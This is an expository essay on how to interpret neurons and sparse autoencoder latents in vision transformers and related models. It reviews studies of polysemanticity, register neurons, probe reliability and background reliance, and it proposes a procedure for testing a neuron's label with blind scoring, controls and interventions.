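The most careful assessment of feedforward neurons comes from Bricken and colleagues, who studied a very small language model with one transformer block and 512 neurons. One of the researchers scored how well an explanation fitted each unit, without knowing whether it was a neuron or a sparse autoencoder latent. He saw text sampled evenly across the unit's range of activations, so that he didn't judge only the extremes. A score above 8 meant that the unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents but 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

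Geva and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, found patterns for every neuron, but they saw only the fragments that activated each neuron most, which may explain much of the difference. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which is consistent with most neurons mixing several features, although some of those patterns could be variations on one theme.

It isn't always clear what counts as one theme. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, describes a neuron that responds to both donuts and carrots. The paper acknowledges that such cases are hard to classify, because a broader concept may cover both. A neuron that stands for food would need only one explanation, but its visualisation might still show only donuts.

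For vision transformers, the evidence mostly concerns units other than feedforward neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, and how far apart they lie when split into two clusters. Both measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. Units in the layer before the output were less clear in ViTs than in ResNets, which the paper attributes to the lack of ReLUs in ViTs. That explanation may not apply to feedforward neurons, whose activation function, GELU, is close to a ReLU.

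Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, report a far larger contrast in a CLIP vision transformer. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. The best raw coordinate of the class token's vector scored 0.01 at every layer tested, while the best sparse autoencoder latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00.

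Much of this gap may arise because the score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. For a coordinate that ranges from −5 to 5, a photograph with an activation of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, half that of the strongest photograph. Ordinary photographs then dominate the average, and the score would be low even if the top hundred all showed parrots. A latent is zero for most photographs, so those photographs get a weight of 0. The table also gives only the best unit in each layer, which reveals little about a typical one.

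Zhou and colleagues found that, for one neuron in their convolutional DINOv3 model, the four photographs with the highest activation had little in common. The images from MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS differed drastically and often showed only texture. They regard these results as a sign of superposition. The results could also mean that the neuron responds to one property that is hard to name, or that some of the methods failed.

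Their larger comparison of neurons with transcoder features is better evidence, though it may favour the features. The features' average rating of 2.90 matches GPT-5.4's rating in the paper's main study, which used features chosen for high activation. If these were the same features, the researchers compared selected features with randomly drawn neurons. Even so, more than a quarter of the neurons had reasonably clear pictures, so some neurons are worth visualising.

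### Visualising latents instead

Some features have no neuron of their own to visualise. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to DNA sequences, but DNA made up only a tiny part of what activated the most similar neuron. They also found a latent that responds to Hebrew, but found no Hebrew in the top examples of any neuron. Someone who visualised all 512 neurons would probably have missed both features.

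The latents also reflect more than patterns in the text. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder, many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. This control matters because an autoencoder will find some set of directions in almost any data.

The latents an autoencoder finds depend on its size. With 512 latents, only one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, three did: one responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. A visualisation of the single latent would cover all three cases, while a visualisation of any one of the three would look like a narrower feature. Neither size is obviously the right one. With 4,096 latents, replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's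 reconstruction still lost 21% of the layer's contribution to predicting text.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) treat autoencoder latents only as candidate features. They note that latents can differ between training runs, split a feature into several related ones, or mix features. Before reading much into a latent's visualisation, it would therefore be sensible to train a second autoencoder and check whether a similar latent appears.

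An autoencoder learns from the activations of real inputs, but images synthesised by activation maximisation can produce network states that no real input does. A latent may then be highly active even though the autoencoder reconstructs the state badly. Measuring the reconstruction error on the finished image would reveal such cases.

### A latent can respond to something elsewhere

Even if a latent has only one meaning, the patch where it fires can be misleading. Attention moves information between patches, so that patch may not contain what made the latent fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in a CLIP ViT-L/14. They used attribution methods, including a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, to trace each activation back to the patches that caused it.

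One latent, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but attribution traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. Cropping the photograph to the most active patch would have removed the pills. The latent fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

To test the attributions, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches of the photograph in order of importance. Latents recovered their activation faster with the order from attribution than with the order from the activation map. A mostly blank image is unusual, but this affects both orders.

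Han and colleagues then inspected 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents that fired at a different position from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. The researchers acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They didn't test neurons, but neurons in late blocks receive vectors that attention has mixed in the same way.

Activation maximisation has an advantage here, because the gradient reaches every pixel that affects the latent, wherever the latent fires. A successful image for "Despair" could contain both the pills and the face, but it wouldn't show whether the latent needs both. Let $p$ and $q$ be the strengths of the pills and the face, each between 0 and 1. The functions $\min(p, q)$ and $(p + q)/2$ both reach their maximum of 1 when $p = q = 1$, so the same image maximises both. If the face is removed, so that $q = 0$,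 the first function drops to 0 and the second to 0.5.

### Neurons that don't detect a visual pattern

Searching for a neuron's preferred image assumes that the neuron detects something in images, but some neurons seem to have other functions. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the source of the unusually long vectors that appear at a few patches in many vision transformers. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly available version of CLIP, these vectors first appeared after the feedforward layer of block 6. Fewer than ten of that layer's neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches.

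The researchers call these register neurons and showed that the neurons control where the long vectors appear. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The long vectors moved to the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches the researchers could arrange them in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

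A visualisation would miss the most important fact about these neurons, which is that they create the long vectors in which the network stores information about the whole image. These vectors tend to appear in uniform areas, so the top photographs would probably contain plain skies and walls, and an optimised image might be smooth and empty. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the neurons detect uniform backgrounds, which is roughly right, but only about when they fire.

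Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence of very large activations in vision transformers that act as constant biases for attention. If such a unit has an activation of 100 for almost any photograph, and optimisation raises it to 103, the finished image shows only what produced the increase of 3.

They mention, too, a 2024 study by Robinson and others of activations that signal the absence of a feature. Imagine a neuron with a pre-activation of

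$$t = 3 - 4a,$$

where $a$ measures how much of a face is present and lies between 0 and 1 for photographs. Any photograph without a face gives the neuron its highest value, 3, so the top exemplars could show anything else. If $a$ can't fall below 0 on synthetic images either, an image of noise is already at the maximum, and the result is just the starting noise.

The result may be worse if the optimiser can push $a$ below 0. At $a = -1$, the pre-activation is 7, and the image contains whatever pattern the network represents as the opposite of a face. The viewer would see a definite pattern and might name the neuron after it, although no photograph contains it. Minimising $t$ would be much more informative because it would produce a face.

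### Whether a convincing picture shows the intended concept

Researchers can also choose a concept first and look for its direction. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the network's activations for images with and without, say, a horse. The probe's weights give a direction, which they can visualise as they would any other unit. A picture that looks like a horse suggests that the direction represents horses, but doesn't prove it.

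Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested that conclusion for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50. They trained an ordinary probe for each concept, collected images that lacked the concept but that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The ordinary probes were 81% accurate, and the second probes still reached 74%, although their training images never contained the concept. The directions of the two probes for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet". Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was evidently the object's usual surroundings.

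Activation maximisation produced images with exaggerated features of the intended concepts, which the researchers took as a sign of some alignment. But when they gave the test photographs random backgrounds, the accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds creates unnatural images, which could explain part of the drop but probably not most of it, because probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%.

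The pictures were still useful, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that activation maximisation exposed cues such as the vegetation and stretches of road in the "car" picture more reliably than the top photographs did. They warn that people who already know the intended concept are prone to confirmation bias, so a viewer who expects a car may overlook the road. The picture also doesn't show how heavily the probe relied on the road.

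## Checking a claim that rests on a visualisation

A picture can suggest that a network relies on roads or backgrounds, but finding out how much requires another kind of experiment. Ghiasi and colleagues drew several general conclusions from their pictures of vision transformers. They tested only some of these with measurements, so the conclusions deserve different degrees of confidence.

### Whether vision transformers use backgrounds more

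Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that their visualisations from vision transformers had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. They also found a neuron in the sixth block of ViT-B/16 that seemed to respond to grass and snow together. In a photograph of a wolf, its activation map was bright only on the background. This is decent evidence that one neuron responds to one kind of background, but it can't show how much the whole network uses backgrounds, or whether a convolutional network uses them less.

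To measure this, they took ImageNet photographs that came with a bounding box around the object and masked either the inside or the outside of the box. They then checked how often the correct class was among the network's top five predictions. The table gives the results as percentages of each network's accuracy on the full photographs.

| Network | Only the object's box visible | Only the background visible |
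|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ViT-B/32 | 93.91 | 28.10 |
| ViT-L/16 | 96.18 | 33.69 |
| ViT-L/32 | 93.89 | 31.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.69 | 18.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.74 | 19.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.58 | 17.53 |
| MobileNetv2 | 86.84 | 15.94 |

All four transformers did better on backgrounds alone than all four convolutional networks. This is much stronger support than the pictures for the claim that transformers use backgrounds more, because the experiment could have come out the other way. But the transformers don't depend more on the background when the object is visible, since removing the background reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 4% and ResNet-50's by about 10%. Ghiasi and colleagues accept both points.

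The transformers' advantage on backgrounds may come from their training data rather than their architecture. The photographs were from ImageNet's training set, so a network could have memorised some of the backgrounds. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) note in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* that the original ViTs also learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset. A fairer test would compare networks with the same training data on new photographs.

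The mask itself can also bias a network's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of photographs and found that ResNet-50 became more likely to predict classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Other fill colours had much the same effect. A small ViT was far less affected, even when they blacked out its pixels in the same way. The mask may therefore partly explain ResNet-50's low score on backgrounds. The bias was weaker when the missing pieces were very large, as a bounding box often is, so it may not explain much of the gap. Jain and colleagues largely removed the bias by training a ResNet on images with missing patches. Repeating the background test on such a network would show how much the mask matters.

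Moayeri and colleagues avoided masks by adding noise to either the object or the background. They had outlines of the objects in about 26,000 images from ten classes, which are more precise than boxes. If $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with a noisy background, $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with a noisy object and $\bar a$ the average of the two, their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

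For example, accuracies of 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object give $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so the score allows a fair comparison between networks with different noise tolerance.

With weak noise, transformers sometimes had lower scores than ResNets, meaning that they were relatively more sensitive to the background. Their scores rose as the noise got stronger, while those of ResNets hardly changed. DeiTs, which have almost the same architecture as ViTs but a different training recipe, scored much lower than ViTs. Scores also depended on the class. For ships, many networks were more sensitive to the background than to the ship. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* also reports mixed results, with ViT coping better than BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, but worse than ResNet-50 in at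 least one comparison. The masking result holds for the networks in the table, but the evidence does not support a general rule about transformers and backgrounds.

### Whether patches keep spatial information

Ghiasi and colleagues also conclude that patches hold information about their own part of the image until the last block, which mixes the information from all the patches. They first saw signs of this in the activation maps, then ran three experiments to test it.

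In one experiment, the researchers cut the class token off from the patches in blocks 1 to 11 of ViT-B/16, so the patches could attend only to each other. In block 12, they inserted a class token with the same fixed value for every image and let it attend to the patches. The network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. The class token can therefore collect most of the information needed for classification in a single block. The error rate still rose from 15.8% to 21.4%, but some of that increase may come from running the network in a way it wasn't trained for.

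This experiment is about the class token, so it doesn't show whether the patches stay local. The patches could exchange information freely with one another in the first 11 blocks and still pass the result to the class token at the end.

In another experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier that normally reads the class token and applied it to each patch after the last block. It was right 75.75% of the time on average and 80.16% for the best patch position. Every patch therefore carries information about the class by then. The researchers also say that all tokens contain roughly the same information, but this doesn't follow, because two patches can both indicate "lizard" and still differ in everything else. Showing that the mixing happens in the last block would also require the accuracy for patches from block 11, preferably with a classifier trained on them.

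The most direct test is in the paper's appendix. For each neuron, Ghiasi and colleagues took the images that activated it most and counted a patch as active if the neuron's value there was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and measured how much activity was left. If a neuron is local, meaning its value at each patch depends only on that patch, blacking out 30 of 100 active patches should leave 70 active. The remaining activity fell in a straight line in every block except the last, as expected for local neurons.

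A straight line for a whole block is weaker evidence than a straight line for each neuron. Suppose every neuron depended on the whole image and switched off abruptly at some point, one after losing 10% of its active patches, another after losing 60%. If these points were evenly spread, the average over neurons would also fall in a straight line. Plotting individual neurons would show whether each one declines steadily or switches off abruptly.

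Other vision transformers have known exceptions. The unusually long vectors that Jiang and colleagues traced to register neurons lose their local content well before the last block. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a simple classifier reached 84.5% on ImageNet when trained on one of these vectors, compared with 85.6% on the class token and 73.3% on a central patch. Researchers first associated such vectors with large models, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small ones, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. They were absent from DINO and DINOv2-B. The conclusion about spatial information is therefore plausible for most patches of ViT-B/16, but it needs checking for each model, and it can fail for a few patches even where it holds for the rest.

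### Whether CLIP neurons represent morbidity and music

The most striking conclusion, that some neurons respond to abstract concepts, has the least support. In a vision transformer trained with CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron in the tenth layer whose synthetic image resembles skulls beside tombstones. The photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, and the researchers suggest that it responds to morbidity. They suggest that another neuron responds to music, because its synthetic image shows a disco ball and the photographs that activate it most show loudspeakers, a record player and a performer.

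For each neuron, the paper shows one synthetic image and seven of the ten photographs with the highest activation. These images are enough to propose a label but not to confirm it, because the first neuron might instead respond to the look of horror films or Halloween decorations, and the second to stage equipment. The paper doesn't test whether the neurons also respond to a funeral wreath or a sheet of music, which fit the proposed labels but look nothing like the photographs.

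There is also a selection problem. A CLIP model of the same size as ViT-B/16 has 36,864 neurons. If the top photographs for one neuron in 1,000 appeared to share an abstract theme by chance, someone who looked through all the neurons would find about 37 such cases. The paper does not report how many neurons the researchers examined or how many had a clear theme.

Ghiasi and colleagues add that ordinary image classifiers lack such neurons, and that learning from captions produces them. This claim compares two populations of neurons, so checking it would require comparable samples from both, labelled by people who don't know which network each neuron came from.

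A synthetic image can't establish on its own what a neuron responds to. In one of the researchers' own examples, the image for another CLIP neuron shows a crowd of people, but the photographs that activate the neuron most show many copies of various objects. The researchers concluded that repetition mattered more than people.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) makes the general idea more plausible. It reports a sparse autoencoder latent in CLIP that responds to photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Another responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The morbidity and music labels lack this kind of test on similar images that should not activate the unit.

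Stevens and colleagues looked for a similar latent in DINOv2, which learns without captions, and found one that also responded to their Brazilian images. However, the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. If they had tested only images of Brazil, they would have given it the wrong label. These examples are still hand-picked and concern latents, so they don't confirm what the two neurons represent.

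### A procedure for checking a label

A researcher who has a picture and a proposed label could check them as follows:

1. State the claim before collecting more evidence. Name the neuron, the property, the most likely alternatives and the result that would count against the label. For example, "this neuron responds to gravel, whether or not there is an animal on it, and does not respond to other rough textures".
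2. Repeat the visualisation from several random starts and with different regularisers. Keep only what recurs.
3. Run the same procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Mix the pictures from both networks and have someone describe them without knowing which is which.
4. Test the label on new images from the whole range of activations. Whoever decides which images show gravel should not know the activations.
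5. Intervene, first by changing the image and measuring the neuron, then by changing the neuron and measuring the network's output.

Steps 2 and 3 test the picture, and so does checking whether it activates earlier layers the way photographs do. The random-weight control is similar to one that Adebayo and others proposed in 2018 for maps of important pixels, which Jain and colleagues describe. If a random network also produces a gravel-like texture, the texture probably comes from the architecture or the optimisation. If it doesn't, the picture depends on training, but the label can still be wrong.

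Step 4 requires new images because a label always fits the images that inspired it. Moayeri and colleagues followed this rule with units just before the output of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For attributes such as a dog's floppy ears, they searched for the unit whose important regions best matched the attribute in that unit's top ten training images. The best match in such a search is usually partly due to luck, so they measured the match again on test images. The match remained good for the cases they report, with an average overlap above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

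The procedure must also allow for a neuron that has no good label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises methods that label neurons from their most activating images for ignoring this possibility.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has labelled a neuron "gravel" and tests it on 1,000 new photographs, of which 60 show gravel. She ranks all 1,000 by activation, and 30 of the top 50 show gravel.

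| | Gravel | No gravel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Other 950 | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The precision, or share of the top 50 that show gravel, is 30/50 = 60%. The recall, or share of the gravel photographs that are in the top 50, is 30/60 = 50%. The base rate is 60/1,000 = 6%, so a neuron unrelated to gravel would have about three gravel photographs in its top 50. Thirty is ten times as many, far more than chance would produce.

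The label is therefore informative but incomplete. It doesn't explain why 20 photographs without gravel strongly activate the neuron, or why 30 of the gravel photographs, half the total, don't. The neuron might respond to a wider range of textures, to gravel only at a certain scale, or, if it is polysemantic, to gravel and something unrelated. Looking at those 50 photographs is the quickest way to find out.

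Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here. Predicting that the gravel photographs and no others are in the top 50 is right in 30 + 920 = 950 cases, or 95%, but predicting that no photograph is in the top 50 is right just as often.

Recall also depends on the cutoff. If the researcher changed the label to "rough texture" and 200 of the photographs fitted it, recall in the top 50 could not exceed 25%, even for a perfect label. It is better to look at the whole ranking. Suppose gravel appears in 18 of the next 150 photographs and in 12 of the last 800. Its share then falls from 60% in the top 50 to 12% and then 1.5%, so the label still carries information about moderate activations. If those 30 photographs were instead spread evenly over the other 950, the label would describe only the neuron's strongest responses.

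None of this shows that gravel causes the activation. If most of the gravel photographs also contain lizards, a neuron that responds to lizards could produce the same table.

### Changing the image

To separate the two, the researcher could remove the gravel from a photograph and keep the lizard, then do the reverse. *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling neurons with a language model, includes such a test for units near the output of a ResNet-50. It uses a generative model to erase only the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. The result is persuasive for those examples, but the generative model may change other details too. As a control, the researcher could erase a different object of similar size from the same photograph and check that the activation stays high.

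With a vision transformer, we can remove part of an image without adding a black area that could affect the neuron's activity. Jain and colleagues did this by leaving out the tokens for the unwanted patches and keeping the position embeddings of the others. If we leave out the lizard's patches and the gravel neuron stays active on the gravel, its activity there doesn't depend on the lizard. But we can't test the gravel the same way, because leaving out its patches also removes the neuron's values there, whatever the neuron responds to. We have to replace the gravel with something else, such as grass.

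### Changing the neuron

A neuron can respond reliably to gravel even if the network makes little use of that neuron. Researchers find out what the network uses a neuron for by changing the neuron's activation and observing how the output changes.

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A separate network encoded each image, and a single linear map converted the encoding into 196 input vectors for GPT-J, which then wrote a caption. For the caption's first noun, the researchers scored each feedforward neuron by multiplying its value by the gradient of the noun's score with respect to that value. This product roughly estimates how much the noun's score would fall without the neuron.

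They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the model's feedforward neurons, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. In one example, removing 100 of the highest-scoring neurons changed the caption from "a man and his horse" to "the soldiers on the road", whereas removing 6,400 random neurons left it intact.

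This is strong evidence that the neurons affect the captions, but weaker evidence about what any one of them represents. The neurons were chosen for their estimated effect on the noun, so a large effect was likely. The changes also weren't always neat. Removing 6,400 neurons that contributed to "cake" changed the caption to "the day". A stricter control would remove neurons with equally high scores for a different word and check that "cake" stays in the caption.

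Schwettmann and colleagues also tested how the neurons respond to images. For 12 kinds of object, the neurons' activation maps matched the object's outline better than random neurons' maps did. This result shows what activates the neurons, which complements the earlier result about what they do.

For each image, *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* selects one feedforward neuron per block and either removes these neurons or doubles their values. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy for two ways of choosing the neurons. MAE-B-16 has almost the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but first learned to fill in missing parts of images.

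| Neurons chosen for | Change | ViT-B/16 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect on the correct class | Removed | −2.40% | −26.50% |
| Joint effect on the correct class | Doubled | +2.04% | +7.28% |
| Highest activation | Removed | +0.07% | −2.80% |
| Highest activation | Doubled | −0.33% | −1.00% |

Removing the most active neuron in every block of ViT-B/16 made practically no difference. Strong activation is therefore a poor guide to importance, and a picture of what strongly activates a neuron can't show that the network needs it. The neurons in the first two rows had an advantage because the method uses the correct class to choose them, so the gains from doubling them don't offer a way to improve the classifier on unlabelled images.

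A small effect from removing a neuron doesn't refute its label either. If several neurons respond to gravel, removing one may change nothing. The same paper found that ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 could lose many neurons and remain accurate if the most influential ones were kept.

The kind of intervention also matters. Setting the register neurons of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero lowers its accuracy considerably. But when Jiang and colleagues moved the neurons' activity from the image patches to an extra, empty token, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Zeroing alone would not have shown that the network depended on the activity but not on its being at any particular patch.

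Stevens and colleagues intervened on sparse autoencoder latents in the vectors passed between blocks. Like Gu and colleagues, they changed each vector only along the latent's direction. In a CLIP model, they reduced a latent they had labelled "blue feathers" while the network processed a photograph of a blue jay. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" latent at every patch of a beach scene. A classifier that labels each part of the image then relabelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest almost unchanged.

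These tests are more specific than measuring a drop in accuracy, because the label predicts how the output should change. But the evidence is mostly individual examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such predictions fail. An equivalent test for the gravel neuron would set its activation to zero on many new photographs and count how often the model relabels the gravel areas and nothing else. Repeating this with other neurons that are equally active on the gravel would show whether the effect is specific to this one.
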